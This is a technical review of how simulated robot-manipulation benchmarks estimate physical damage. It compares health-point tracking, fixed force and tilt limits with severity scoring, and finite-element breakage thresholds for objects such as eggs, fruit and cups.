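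Amodei and colleagues also discuss penalising a robot's influence, meaning its ability to cause effects. People might prefer that a robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never spills any. A crude penalty on influence could lead the robot to break the vase now, because doing so removes its ability to break the vase later.

The damage to the vase is also a side effect, but damage and side effects often differ. A box stuck in a corner is a permanent side effect, though the box is undamaged. If the robot crushes an egg while fetching it, the egg is damaged, but this is not a side effect because the egg is the object of the task, not part of the rest of the environment. Side effects can also be welcome, and Amodei and colleagues see no reason to avoid one that everybody likes.

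They also differ in how they are computed. A rigid-body simulator has no variable for a crack, so crushing the egg changes neither the distance penalty nor the reachability penalty, while sliding a glass 5 centimetres increases the distance penalty. Balaji and colleagues add the health of every object to the state. An impact measure could then treat breaking a glass as irreversible, because the glass's health cannot rise again. This approach loses some of the generality that Amodei and colleagues hoped for, since somebody has to specify how fragile each object is, though that list is shorter than a list of every mishap in every task.

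### Hard cases

Breakage that a task requires does not count as damage. A robot making an omelette has to crack an egg, so the crack is exempt if the egg ends up in the bowl. If the robot crushes the egg on the way from the fridge, that still counts as damage. The simulator therefore needs information about which objects the task uses up, and where and when they should break. The instruction may not include this information, because "make an omelette" does not mention breaking anything.

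Wiping a counter requires force, so a low limit on contact force would penalise a robot for wiping properly. The simulator has to model how much force removes the dirt and how much the counter and the arm can withstand. If the dirt comes off at 15 newtons and the counter and arm can both withstand 60, a robot that presses with 40 newtons wastes effort but damages nothing.

Fan and colleagues use tilt as a proxy for spilling and allow a held object to tilt by up to 15 degrees. They switch this limit off for the task of putting a bottle into a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle. Exemptions apply to the whole episode, which avoids false alarms but, they acknowledge, can miss violations in phases where the limit would make sense. A simulator that tracked whether the bottle was corked and how full it was could check for spilled wine directly.

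A bruise that the robot causes counts as damage even if it appears after the episode has ended, as can happen when a gripper squeezes a pear. The simulator therefore has to predict the bruise from the load at the time, which requires a value for how much load the flesh can bear before it deforms permanently. Park and colleagues do something similar with strawberries and boiled potatoes. They use permanent deformation inside the tissue as a proxy for lost quality and do not model the visible mark.

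Slow wear of the robot is harder to classify. Every task requires motion, and every motion wears the joints a little, so only wear beyond what careful execution would cause can count as damage. Balaji and colleagues reduce health only when a load exceeds a threshold, so repeated loads below it never add up. Fan and colleagues cap joint torque at 87 newton-metres, so an arm could work at 85 newton-metres all year without a violation. To track wear, a simulator would need each joint's load history over many episodes and a model of how its parts fatigue.

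A robot can break an object without touching it. For example, it might push a box that tips a bottle, which then knocks over a glass. Balaji and colleagues catch this kind of damage because they add up the contact forces on the glass regardless of what exerts them. The same method would also penalise the robot for a glass that fell because the scene was badly built. Telling the two cases apart requires working out what would have happened without the robot. The simulator could rerun the episode from the same starting state with the arm parked, but that would mean simulating everything twice.

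A glass may already be cracked before the robot touches it. Damage is defined as a change, so the existing crack doesn't count as damage by the robot, but any spreading under the gripper does. To account for this, a simulator needs each object's initial condition and a lower damage threshold for objects that are already weakened. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, every object starts with a health of 100, which in effect assumes that every object is new.

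Finally, a robot may do damage to prevent something worse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) accepts knocking over a vase to save a life, but not knocking over an inhabited building. The same question arises when only property is at stake, for example if a robot breaks a vase while pulling a burning tea towel off the stove. It is simplest to record the vase as damaged and judge separately whether the loss was worth it. To support that judgement, the simulator would have to model what the fire would have destroyed and include a value for each object.

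This case conflicts with the requirement that the robot be the cause. If a measure includes only damage that the robot caused, the robot is penalised for the vase and gets no credit for saving the kitchen. If a measure includes all damage in the scene, the rescue improves the score, but the robot is also penalised for the lamp that the cat knocked over. For a robot whose job is to put away groceries, the narrower measure is probably better.

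### What any measure of damage needs

The hard cases lead to four requirements. A measure has to be object-specific, because a load that leaves a walnut intact destroys an egg. It has to be task-aware, so that breaking eggs for an omelette does not count as an accident. It has to establish that the robot caused the damage. And it has to cover the whole episode, because later actions can hide what went wrong. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes off the stains afterwards, so a check of the final state would miss the mistake.

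Three existing measures meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Requirement | Balaji and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-specific | Yes, with limits for each part of an object | Yes, with a limit for each grip | Largely not: contact ceilings are 200 newtons whatever the object |
| Task-aware | No, the signal is the same for every task | In part, through an assumed use for each object | Yes, limits apply only where they suit the task |
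| Attributed to the robot | No, loads count whatever their source | Yes, only the gripper's squeeze counts | In part: some limits name the arm or the held object, others do not |
| Whole episode | Yes, health falls step by step | Grips only, without drops or impacts | Yes, with severity taken from the worst moment |

The gap in attribution matters less than it seems to in current benchmarks, because their scenes usually contain no people or pets and little moves unless the robot moves it. Nearly all the damage in an episode is therefore the robot's. The gap would matter in a simulated home where someone else was using the kitchen. *OOPSIEVERSE*'s lack of task-awareness is already a practical limit, because its damage signal would penalise a robot for cracking an egg for an omelette unless the designer exempted that egg by hand.

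## Estimating damage from what the simulator records

A rigid-body simulator cannot simulate a wine glass breaking, but at every time step it records how hard other objects press on the glass and how the glass moves. Some simulators also record temperatures and liquids. Researchers can estimate damage from these records in two ways. They can give every object health points and subtract points whenever the load on the object is too high, or they can set fixed limits on quantities such as force and tilt and check whether the robot exceeded them.

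Balaji and colleagues use health points in DamageSim, the program that adds damage tracking to their two simulators, while Fan and colleagues use fixed limits. One method can count an episode as damaging when the other does not, mainly because DamageSim's thresholds vary by object, whereas Fan and colleagues apply the same force limits to every object.

### Health points

DamageSim treats each object as a set of links, the rigid parts that joints connect. A wine glass is a single link, while a robot arm has one for each segment. Every link starts the episode with 100 points. At each physics step, three formulas work out the mechanical, thermal and fluid damage to the link, and the program subtracts the total:

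*h(t) = h(t − 1) − (d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)*

An object's health is the health of its most damaged link. If one gripper finger has 20 points left and the robot's nine other links have 100 each, the robot's health is 20. An average would give 92 and obscure the damage to the finger. But the minimum can miss damage to other links. If a second finger then drops from 100 points to 30, the robot's health stays at 20.

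Losing health does not change how an object behaves in the simulation. A glass with zero health stays on the shelf, and the robot can still pick it up. Balaji and colleagues chose this so that existing tasks would run exactly as before. Researchers can give the policy the health scores as input, end the episode when a score reaches zero, or subtract the lost health from the training reward.

### From contact forces to mechanical damage

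A glass can break because something hits it or because something squeezes it. A blow changes the glass's motion abruptly, while a squeeze puts a heavy load on it and barely moves it. DamageSim uses the acceleration of the link to tell these cases apart:

1. It reads every contact force on the link, and the link's acceleration.
2. It splits each force into a part along the line of the acceleration and a part at right angles to it.
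3. It adds up the sizes of the parts along the acceleration to get *F∥*, and the sizes of the other parts to get *F⊥*.
4. It combines the two sums into one load, *load = αF∥ + βF⊥*.
5. It computes the damage for this step, *d_mech = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)*.

The weights *α* and *β* set how sensitive the object is to blows and to sustained pressure. A paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a squeeze, so its *β* should be larger than its *α*. The scale *Λ* sets how many points are deducted for each newton above the threshold.

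Step 3 adds the sizes of the forces, so opposite forces do not cancel. If two jaws each press on an egg with 10 newtons, both sums include the squeeze even though the egg does not move.

For the wine glass, Balaji and colleagues set *α* to 1, *β* to 0.5, the threshold to 15 and *Λ* to 100. Suppose the cereal box knocks the glass forward with 10 newtons while the bottles on either side pinch it with 6 newtons each. Ignoring friction and the weight of the glass, *F∥* is 10 and *F⊥* is 12. The load is 1 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16, which is 1 above the threshold. Multiplying that excess by *Λ* gives 100 points of damage, which takes the glass from perfect health to zero in a single step.

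The glass's graded health score works almost like a yes-or-no limit. In one step, a load of 15 newtons does no harm and a load of 16 destroys the glass, so only loads between the two leave it partly damaged. Exceeding 15 newtons by just 0.05 removes 5 points, which is enough to fail the safety criterion in the imitation-learning experiments, where every object had to stay above 95.

By contrast, an object with the default settings has a threshold of 30, a *Λ* of 0.1 and both weights set to 1. At a load of 40 it loses 1 point per step and lasts for 100 steps. Destroying it in one step would take a load of 1,030.

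The table converts some of the published settings into newtons. The second column gives the total force at which damage begins when the force acts entirely along the acceleration, and the third gives the threshold when the force acts entirely across it. The last column gives the excess load that would use up all 100 points in one step.

| Object | Force along the acceleration | Force across it | Excess load that destroys it in one step |
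|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| Bottle of beer | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| Bottle of wine | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Plate | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 300 | 100 |
| Bag of flour | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Box of crackers | 2,000 | 250 | 100 |
| Robot | 7,000 | 70 | 500 |
| Default object | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, the bag of flour on the crowded shelf can take a blow 100 times as hard as the wine glass can, so a robot that pushes the box in on the flour's side will almost never lose points. The robot's own settings make it nearly immune to blows and fairly sensitive to sustained pressure, which suits tasks such as wiping a counter.

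### Two gaps in the formula

The first gap is that Balaji and colleagues do not say how DamageSim handles an object that does not accelerate. Zero acceleration has no direction, so the split into *F∥* and *F⊥* is undefined. The natural choice would be to count the whole force as *F⊥*, since *F⊥* is meant to capture load without movement.

Accelerations that are tiny but not zero are still a problem. Simulated objects in a grip tend to jitter slightly, and the direction of the jitter determines how the formula classifies the force. Suppose a gripper holds the wine glass with 10 newtons per jaw. If the glass jitters along the line between the jaws, *F∥* is 20, the load is 20 and the glass is destroyed. With the same grip, if it jitters up and down, *F⊥* is 20, the load is 10 and the glass is unharmed. A program could avoid this by ignoring the direction of accelerations below some small value.

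The direction of a force affects the damage estimate even when *α* and *β* are equal. A force at 45 degrees to the acceleration adds about 0.71 of its size to each sum, or 1.41 times its size in total. A 25-newton push on a default object therefore does no damage if it lines up with the acceleration, but exceeds the threshold of 30 if it acts at 45 degrees.

The second gap is that DamageSim subtracts points at every physics step, but its published formulas contain no factor for the length of the step. At a load of 40, a default object lasts one second in a simulation that takes 100 steps per second, but only a fifth of a second in one that takes 500. The same push can therefore do five times as much damage in the simulation with the shorter step. Multiplying *Λ* by the step length would fix this. The wine glass is less affected because it usually loses all its points in one step.

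Taken literally, the formula also counts the force of a table holding up an object. A 4-kilogram object presses on the table with about 39 newtons, so with the default settings it would lose nearly a point per step while at rest. The settings for heavy furniture avoid this problem. For the pedestal table, both weights are 0.1 and the threshold is 150, so it can bear 1,500 newtons. Anyone adding a heavy object to a scene would have to adjust its settings in the same way, or leave out contacts that existed at the start of the episode.

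### Heat and liquid

The thermal formula compares an object's temperature *T* with a tolerated range:

*d_therm = Λ · (T − T_hot) above the range, Λ · (T_cold − T) below it, and 0 inside it*

Balaji and colleagues allow separate scales for heat and cold in the general version, but their code uses a single scale for both. The robot tolerates temperatures from −20 to 40 degrees and loses 1 point per step for each degree outside that range. If it reaches into a fireplace and its temperature rises to 60 degrees, it loses 20 points per step and has none left after five steps. A laptop at the same temperature loses only 1 point per step, because its limit is 50 degrees and its scale is a tenth of the robot's. A designer would give a pan a high limit or a small scale, and a plastic toy a low limit or a large scale.

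OmniGibson, the simulator that supplies the temperatures, records one temperature per object, not one per link. A robot therefore has a single recorded temperature, even when its hand is in a fire and its base is far away from it.

Liquids in OmniGibson consist of particles, and the fluid formula counts how many of them touch a link:

*d_fluid = Λ · max(count − threshold, 0)*

A laptop tolerates 20 particles and then loses 5 points per step for each additional one. It loses 10 points per step with 22 particles on it and is destroyed at once with 40. The robot tolerates 10 particles and loses 10 points for each one above that. For a waterproof object, the designer sets a very high threshold or a scale close to zero.

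The thresholds only make sense for one particle size. If a designer halved the particles' diameter to make the water look better, the same volume of water would contain eight times as many particles, and a harmless splash could ruin the laptop. The formula also ignores where the water lands, as long as it touches the link. Under the formula, twenty drops on the keyboard do no damage, however long they stay there.

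### Fixed limits

Fan and colleagues record forces, positions, angles and torques while a policy runs on an existing benchmark, then check the recording against eight limits instead of tracking health. The tasks and success tests stay the same, so the success rates can still be compared with those published by other groups.

| Quantity | Limit | Basis for the limit | Severe value |
|---|---|---|---|
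| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | Standard for contact with people | 400 N |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | Same standard | 400 N |
| Largest force at any contact | 200 N | Same standard | 400 N |
| Movement of an object outside the task | 5 mm | Boundary between touching and pushing | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | Cautious sign of spilling | 30° |
| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm | Early sign of a drop | 5 cm |
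| Torque in any arm joint | 87 N·m | Rating of four joints of the Franka Panda arm | 174 N·m |
| Arm touching itself | None allowed | Shape of the arm | – |

The standard in the table is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. According to Fan and colleagues, it sets force limits for different regions of the human body. They required every limit to come from a standard, a hardware rating, an earlier benchmark or some other physical reference, and fixed all of them before testing any policy. This kept them from choosing limits that would make a particular policy look good or bad.

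They write the limits in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. The condition for contact force, for example, is that the force stays below 200 newtons at every step of the episode. Each condition also has a margin, the smallest gap between the limit and the measured value at any step:

*ρ = minₜ (limit − measured value at step t)*

*ρ* is 50 if the hardest contact in an episode is 150 newtons, and −100 if it is 300 newtons. An episode counts as safe if no margin is negative.

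The tilt limit applies only while the gripper holds an object more than 5 centimetres above its starting height. The program measures tilt from the object's starting orientation, so a bottle that starts and stays on its side passes. The force limits exclude contacts present at the start of the episode, such as a pot standing on a stove, so a heavy object at rest does not cause the trouble it could cause in DamageSim.

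The two methods also combine forces differently. DamageSim adds up all the forces on an object, while Fan and colleagues use only the largest contact force. If two jaws squeeze a box with 150 newtons each, DamageSim counts 300 newtons, and Fan and colleagues count 150, which is within their fixed limit.

### Switching a limit off

Opening a drawer means touching furniture and moving part of it. To avoid penalising the robot for that, Fan and colleagues tag each task and apply a limit only if the task has all the tags that the limit requires and none that it excludes.

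The tags come from the benchmark, the kind of task and the object. The benchmark's tags list what its recordings contain. LIBERO's recordings, for example, do not identify contacts between the arm and furniture, so the limit on those contacts is switched off for the whole benchmark and the general limit on contact force is used instead. The task tags come from seven templates, such as picking and placing, pushing, or turning a knob. An empty bowl has the object tag "non-spillable", which switches off the tilt limit.

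For the drawer, the rules switch off the limit on contact between arm and furniture, the limit on the movement of other objects, and all the limits on held objects. The general limits on contact force and joint torque still apply, as does the ban on the arm touching itself, so a robot that slams the drawer shut with 250 newtons still breaks a limit. Each of the 58 tasks has between three and seven limits.

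Tags are less work than a separate list for every task, and Fan and colleagues needed no exceptions for individual tasks. But a tag covers the whole episode. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to turn on the stove and then put a moka pot on it. Turning the knob counts as moving part of the scene, so the limit on moving other objects does not apply even while the robot carries the pot. The robot could use the pot to push a neighbouring object across the stove without breaking that limit. Separate tags for each phase would prevent this, but the program would have to detect when each phase ends.

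### Grading a violation

A plain limit treats 201 newtons and 500 newtons alike. To separate them, Fan and colleagues define a Violation Severity Index, which runs from 0 to 1. For each limit, the severity is

*d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / (severe value − limit))*

The severe value for contact force is 400 newtons, so the divisor is 200. A contact of 201 newtons exceeds the limit by 1 newton and has a severity of 0.005. A contact of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Any contact of the arm with itself also scores 1, because there is no amount to grade.

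An episode's score is the severity of its worst violation, or 0 if it has none, and a policy's index is the average score over all its episodes. If a policy breaks a limit in 20 per cent of its episodes and each of those scores 0.5, its index is 0.1. A policy that breaks a limit in 10 per cent of its episodes, each scoring 1, has the same index. Reporting the share of unsafe episodes alongside the index helps distinguish such policies.

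Because the score depends only on the worst moment, one blow of 300 newtons and ten such blows both score 0.5. DamageSim would subtract points for each blow, at least if the object survived the first. Some evidence supports Fan and colleagues' use of the peak. In LIBERO episodes with excessive force, the force typically stayed above the limit for no more than one control step at a time, or a twentieth of a second, so the duration of a spike is a poor measure of its severity. Displaced and tilted objects, by contrast, typically stayed beyond their limits for one to three seconds.

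The index puts newtons, millimetres and degrees on one scale, but equal scores do not mean equal harm. Moving a salt shaker by 10 millimetres scores 1, the same as a 400-newton blow. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that a severe value marks where a violation clearly exceeds what the limit was meant to catch. Readers therefore cannot tell from an average over many kinds of violation whether a policy tends to break things or nudge them.

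### Rules about order, and a warning band

Some mistakes concern the order of events rather than a quantity, such as letting go of a cup before it rests on the table. *SafeManip*, which also runs on existing RoboCasa tasks, can express rules against such mistakes. Fan and colleagues write that researchers fill in rule templates for each task, and the program turns each rule into a small state machine that follows the episode and returns pass or fail. The result doesn't show how badly a rule was broken, so a cup that falls 2 millimetres and one that falls off the counter would fail equally, even though the distance matters more for damage than the order of events.

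Lyu and colleagues go the other way and start counting before anything has gone wrong. Their safety margin *q* has a warning band between zero and a buffer *ε*, and each step inside the band or beyond it adds to a cumulative safety cost:

*CC = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ · gₖ( max(0, εₖ − qₖ(t)) )*

The sums run over all time steps *t* and all hazards *k*, such as force, heat or too little clearance. The weight *wₖ* sets how much a hazard counts, and the function *gₖ* sets how quickly its penalty grows as the margin shrinks.

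Suppose the force limit is 20 newtons, the buffer is 5, the weight is 1 and *g* leaves its input unchanged. A push of 17 newtons has a margin of 3 and a penalty of 2 per step. A push of 22 newtons breaks the limit, with a margin of −2 and a penalty of 7 per step. Ten steps at 17 newtons have a total penalty of 20, almost three times the penalty for one step at 22, although only the harder push was a violation. If *g* squares its input, the ten steps total 40 and the single step 49, which reverses the order. The choice of *g* can therefore change which of two policies looks safer, and Lyu and colleagues do not publish their functions, weights or buffers. They do report violations separately, which limits the problem.

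The warning band can show risk that a list of violations would miss. In one of their episodes, a robot lifts a pot and completes the task without crossing the hard limit, but spends about 40 per cent of the time too close to a heat source. Their heat margin is the distance from the hot region minus a minimum safe radius. DamageSim would subtract no health points in this episode unless the simulated temperature of the arm or the pot left the tolerated range. The cumulative cost is therefore better for measuring caution, and health points are better for measuring harm.

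### Who chooses the numbers?

One possible objection to DamageSim is that its damage estimates only reflect its designers' assumptions. Someone has to choose two weights, a threshold and a scale for every object, and Balaji and colleagues publish no breaking tests to support their values. Some of the choices look odd. The beer bottle has the same settings as the wine glass, while the wine bottle is set to withstand more than three times the load. Lifting an egg is one of the tasks, but the published table has no entry for the egg, so readers cannot tell from it how hard a gripper may squeeze one.

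Balaji and colleagues concede that users must enter the settings by hand and that the computed damage may differ from real damage. They reply that the aim is to flag unsafe interactions, not to reproduce every property of a material. Users can copy the settings of a similar object and adjust them after a few trials, and the team expects language models to take over much of this work. They also trained policies on demonstrations that DamageSim had rated safe, and these policies caused less visible damage on a real arm.

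This reply works when careful and careless behaviour differ widely. A glass dropped on the floor receives a far harder blow than one the robot sets down gently, so a wide range of thresholds would separate the two. For brittle objects the scale hardly matters either, since halving the wine glass's *Λ* only widens the band of partial damage from 1 newton to 2. The reply is weaker for gripping and pressing, where a robot has to use some force and the threshold determines how much is too much. In those tasks the same grip can count as damaging with a threshold of 15 and harmless with a threshold of 30. Deriving thresholds from the strength and shape of each object would make them easier to justify, but would require more computation.

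### A limit meant for people

The limit of 200 newtons has a different weakness. It comes from a standard for contact with people, which is a reasonable source where the robot might touch someone, but the benchmark scenes contain bowls, bottles and cupboards, and no people. Two hundred newtons is about the weight of a 20-kilogram object, which is far more than enough to crush an egg or a wine glass but probably too little to damage a solid worktop.

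In the shelf example, suppose the robot pushes the cereal box against the wine glass and pins the glass to the back wall with a steady 20 newtons. The box and the wall each press on the glass, so *F⊥* is 40. At a load of 20, DamageSim counts the glass as destroyed. The force is a tenth of the fixed limit, so the episode counts as safe if the glass moved less than 5 millimetres, which is a serious miss for a measure of damage. Now suppose the robot gently slides the glass 8 millimetres to one side. DamageSim finds no damage, but the fixed limits raise a false alarm, recording a violation with a severity of 0.6.

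Fan and colleagues describe their limits as stand-ins that others can change, and do not claim that an episode within them would be safe in reality. They list a stricter limit of 50 newtons for pressing a fragile held object against furniture, but do not use it in the main results. Under DamageSim's settings, even 50 newtons would be too high a limit for the wine glass.

One of their own experiments strengthens the objection. They tried adding a ninth limit, on the twisting load where the robot touches something, as when it levers a drawer open. This took fewer than 100 lines of code, and checking 600 stored episodes took 1.3 seconds on one processor core. They still left the new limit out of the score, because the only number they had was the 87 newton-metre rating of the arm's joints, and they decided that a rating for joints does not carry over to contacts. The same reasoning counts against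 applying a limit for human bodies to crockery.

One defence of the 200-newton limit is that it at least catches rough handling. A robot that leans on a cupboard with that much force, about the weight of 20 kilograms, is probably doing something wrong, even if the cupboard can bear it. It makes sense to read violations as signs of poor force control, not as estimates of breakage.

### Would other thresholds change the results?

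If the limits are somewhat arbitrary, the results should not depend on them too much. Fan and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same recordings with different limits. The table gives the average safety rate under each set of limits.

| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |
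| Movement limit of 10 mm | 80.3% | 49.2% |
| Movement limit of 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Tilt limit of 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% |
| Torque limit of 176 N·m | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N, 50 mm, 30° and 176 N·m together | 94.9% | 81.8% |

The safety rate depends on the force limit. In the RoboCasa kitchens, about a quarter of episodes are safe with a limit of 100 newtons and about three quarters with a limit of 500. A statement such as "half of all episodes were unsafe" is therefore hard to interpret without the limit. No episode in either benchmark reached the torque limit or broke the slipping limit, so the results depend only on the other six limits.

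Fan and colleagues reply that the order of the policies matters more than the rates, and that the order is fairly stable. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of policies and is 1 if all pairs keep their order and 0 if half of them swap. Over six moderate changes to the limits, the average tau was 0.84. But in a third of those comparisons, the change affected no policy's score, so the order could not change. Without them, the average is 0.75.

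Changing the force limit affects the rankings more. With the limit at 100 newtons, tau for the safety rate falls to 0.55, so more than a fifth of the pairs of policies swap places. With the limit at 500 newtons, tau is 0.68, and the policy with the best safety rate loses its sole lead in all five groups of tasks. The claim that the rankings are stable holds for tilt and torque and is roughly right for movement. For force, the rankings support broad comparisons between good and bad policies but not the choice of a single best one.

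The recorded forces are uncertain. Fan and colleagues note that MuJoCo resolves contacts once per step, which smooths out short impacts, so the peak values partly reflect how the simulator works. To see how much the results depended on isolated spikes, they counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps. This removed 64 per cent of the force violations on LIBERO and 30 per cent on RoboCasa-365. Even under this stricter rule, many policies had successful episodes that broke a limit.

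Balaji and colleagues report no comparable test for DamageSim, although it relies on the same kind of force readings and its version for RoboCasa also runs on MuJoCo. The uncertainty could matter more for DamageSim, because when 1 newton separates an unharmed wine glass from a destroyed one, a small error in a contact force can decide the outcome of an episode. A simple check would be to rescore stored episodes with every threshold halved, and again with every threshold doubled, and report how many verdicts change.

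## Computing breakage from material properties

Health points and fixed limits both compare a force with a number that somebody chose in advance, and that number is the same wherever the gripper holds the object. Real objects are stronger in some places than in others. *DefGraspSim* (Huang, Narang and colleagues, 2022) simulated a gripper squeezing a plastic cup and found that the cup deformed a lot at the lip and little at the base. A paper cup, by contrast, often has a rolled brim that stiffens the top, so the brim may survive a grip that would crush the wall below it.

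Eggs show the same effect in real tests. Half an eggshell breaks at about 50 newtons if the load presses on the sharp end, but at about 35 if it presses on the equator. A single threshold of 45 newtons would count a load of 40 at the equator as harmless, although it breaks the shell. A threshold of 35 would fix that error but would wrongly count a load of 40 on the sharp end as damage.

Park and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a new threshold for each grip from the object's shape, its material, and the place and direction of the squeeze.

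### From a recorded grip to a verdict

The method relies on ManiPhysicsZoo, a library of 91 objects. Each entry contains a 3D model with real dimensions, the material's properties and the publications that the values come from. The egg's entry gives a shell thickness of 0.36 millimetres, a stiffness of 30 gigapascals and a tensile strength of 19.9 megapascals, which is the pulling force per unit area at which the shell cracks.

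Some published values depend on the test as well as the material. One study of strawberries, for example, reports the force at which the fruit failed under compression, which varies with the test equipment and the loading speed. In such cases, Park and colleagues simulate the published test and adjust the unknown properties until the simulation reproduces the published result. Other values come from a similar material, such as loquat flesh for the inside of a plum. The library labels each value by how it was obtained, so users can see which ones rest on weaker evidence.

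The assessment then works as follows:

1. A policy runs an ordinary episode in LIBERO or SimplerEnv, where the objects are rigid and the success test is unchanged.
2. The program looks for grips, meaning periods of at least 0.2 seconds in which both jaws touch the object. For each grip it records the two contact points, the direction of the squeeze and the largest sustained force.
3. After the episode, the program builds a finite-element model of the object, which divides it into small pieces and calculates the stress and deformation in each. It places a soft silicone pad at each contact point.
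4. A physics solver moves the pads together in small increments until the object meets its damage criterion. The force per jaw at that moment is the damage load *R*.
5. The program converts *R* into a threshold *F_dmg* that it can compare with forces from a rigid-body simulator.
6. If the recorded force exceeds *F_dmg*, the grip counts as damaging. One such grip is enough for the whole episode to count as damaging.

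Step 5 is necessary because a rigid object does not give way. Real pads and real fruit compress, which lets the jaws move closer to their target opening and so reduces the gripper's force. The conversion is

*F_dmg = R + κq*

where *q* is the total distance the pads have closed when the damage occurs, and *κ* is 500 newtons per metre for both simulated grippers. Suppose a fruit is damaged at 8 newtons, after the pads have closed by 4 millimetres. The threshold is then 8 + 500 × 0.004 = 10 newtons. A recorded force of 9 newtons passes, because a real gripper with the same settings would be pushing with only 7 newtons by the time the pads had closed that far.

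Sometimes the solver fails to find an answer. The program then uses the median threshold of the five nearest grips on the same object.

### Brittle, soft and thin-walled objects

No single criterion suits an egg, a potato and a paper cup, so Park and colleagues use three.

A brittle object begins to break when the largest tensile stress in it reaches the material's tensile strength. A single crack counts as damage, so it does not matter how much of the object is under that stress.

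Soft foods count as damaged when at least 1 per cent of their volume has a permanent strain of 0.2 per cent or more. The volume condition allows for the small dent that almost any grip on a strawberry would leave under the gripper's pads.

A thin-walled container fails if the permanent strain reaches 0.2 per cent at any point in its wall. The plastic portion cup also fails if the pads close far enough for its opposite walls to meet, because it would then have lost its usable shape.

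The table gives the force per jaw needed to lift each object and the median force at which the solver found damage.

| Object | Response | Force to lift it (N) | Median force at damage (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Brittle | 0.43 | 5.1 |
| Cherry tomato | Brittle | 0.57 | 11.0 |
| Walnut | Brittle | 0.10 | 63.5 |
| Boiled potato | Soft | 0.63 | 8.2 |
| Strawberry | Soft | 0.15 | 6.4 |
| Plum | Soft | 0.52 | 32.3 |
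| Small paper cup | Thin-walled | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Takeaway paper cup | Thin-walled | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| Portion cup | Thin-walled | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Yakult bottle | Thin-walled | 0.40 | 17.0 |

Every object can be lifted safely in principle, but the margin varies. The egg can withstand about 12 times the grip force needed to lift it, and the takeaway cup less than 6 times. The forces that would damage the objects are all far below Fan and colleagues' fixed limit of 200 newtons.

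### How well the eggshell model predicts breakage

Park and colleagues tested their eggshell model against published experiments in which a load pressed on half a shell until it broke. They took the model's material properties from separate tests on small pieces of shell and did not adjust them to fit the breaking loads.

| Position of the load | Predicted breaking load (N) | Measured breaking load (N) | Difference |
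|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp end | 57.6 | about 50 | +15% |
| Blunt end | 55.8 | about 46 | +21% |
| Equator | 37.8 | about 35 | +8% |

The model correctly predicts that the shell is weakest at the equator, and its errors are small for a natural material. It somewhat overestimates the shell's strength in all three cases.

This is good evidence about when a shell breaks, but the benchmark's criterion for the egg is an earlier event, the first crack on the inside of the shell directly under the pad. In the simulated half-shell tests, that crack begins at 1.5 to 6.3 newtons, depending on where the load is placed and how widely it is spread. The original experimenters described a first crack that stops before the shell breaks, which makes the criterion plausible. But Park and colleagues give no measured load for that crack, so the errors of 8 to 21 per cent cannot be taken as the error in the 5-newton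 threshold.

The evidence for the other objects is weaker. In a simulated compression of whole tomatoes, the model's force was within 4 per cent of the measured force at the point where the real fruit burst. But the simulated tomato had not yet met the damage criterion, so the model did not predict the bursting. The potato model came within about 8.5 per cent of the stresses measured in potatoes from harvests not used to fit it. The strawberry model has reproduced only the measurement used to fit it, and no breaking test supports the thresholds for the cups and the bottle.

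Park and colleagues acknowledged this difference and made the criteria more lenient where they had no measured failure for comparison. That is another reason for the 1 per cent allowance in soft foods.

Errors in a threshold matter less when the recorded forces are far above it. Among successful episodes with damage, the median force on the egg, the potato and the paper cups was 2 to 6 times the threshold, so a 20 per cent error would rarely change whether an episode counts as damaging. Forces on the strawberry in SimplerEnv and the cherry tomato in LIBERO were close to the threshold, so the same error could easily change the result.

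### What the solver leaves out

The method covers only grips with a jaw on each side of the object, not drops, impacts or one-sided pushes. It would miss the cereal box knocking the wine glass off the shelf, where DamageSim would register the impact.

The solver also runs after the episode, so it can't affect what the robot does. If the gripper squeezes a paper cup too hard, the simulated robot carries on as though it had a good hold, but a real crushed cup might slip out or spill its contents. The episode is correctly marked as damaging, but the robot may have succeeded in simulation where a real one could not.

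Park and colleagues have not yet compared the verdicts with damage done by a physical robot, and they do not claim that the simulated gripping forces match those of any particular gripper. The forces depend on the controller settings, and the solver assumes silicone pads that spread the load. A gripper with hard, narrow fingers would probably damage an egg at a lower force.

Computing time is another obstacle. The median run took about 4.5 minutes for a boiled potato and 9 minutes for a strawberry, while one run for a small paper cup took 49 minutes. At 9 minutes each, 1,000 strawberry grips would take more than six days if run one after another. Researchers can run many grips in parallel and reuse results for identical ones, which makes the method practical for scoring a benchmark. It is much less practical for reinforcement learning, where the policy needs a reward after every step.

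### Letting objects deform during the simulation

The alternative is to simulate a soft object from the start, so that it deforms while the gripper holds it. Huang and colleagues did this with a finite-element simulator, trying 50 grips on each of 34 objects at each of four stiffnesses. There were 6,800 grips in all, and each took 2 to 7 minutes to simulate.

The simulated gripper closes until it applies 1.3 times the force needed to hold the object's weight by friction. A platform under the object then moves down, leaving the object hanging from the gripper. The program records the highest stress and the largest deformation anywhere in the object. Before measuring deformation, it subtracts the rigid movement that best matches the object's new position, so that moving or turning the object does not count as deformation.

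This study covers only grips, with no robot arm or task. The gripper applies a force that the researchers calculated, whereas Park and colleagues assess the force that a policy used. The four stiffnesses range from that of skin to that of hard plastic and are not those of particular objects. The 6,800 grips therefore show how an object would respond if its material had one of these stiffnesses. A user still has to supply the material's breaking stress to find out whether the object would be damaged.

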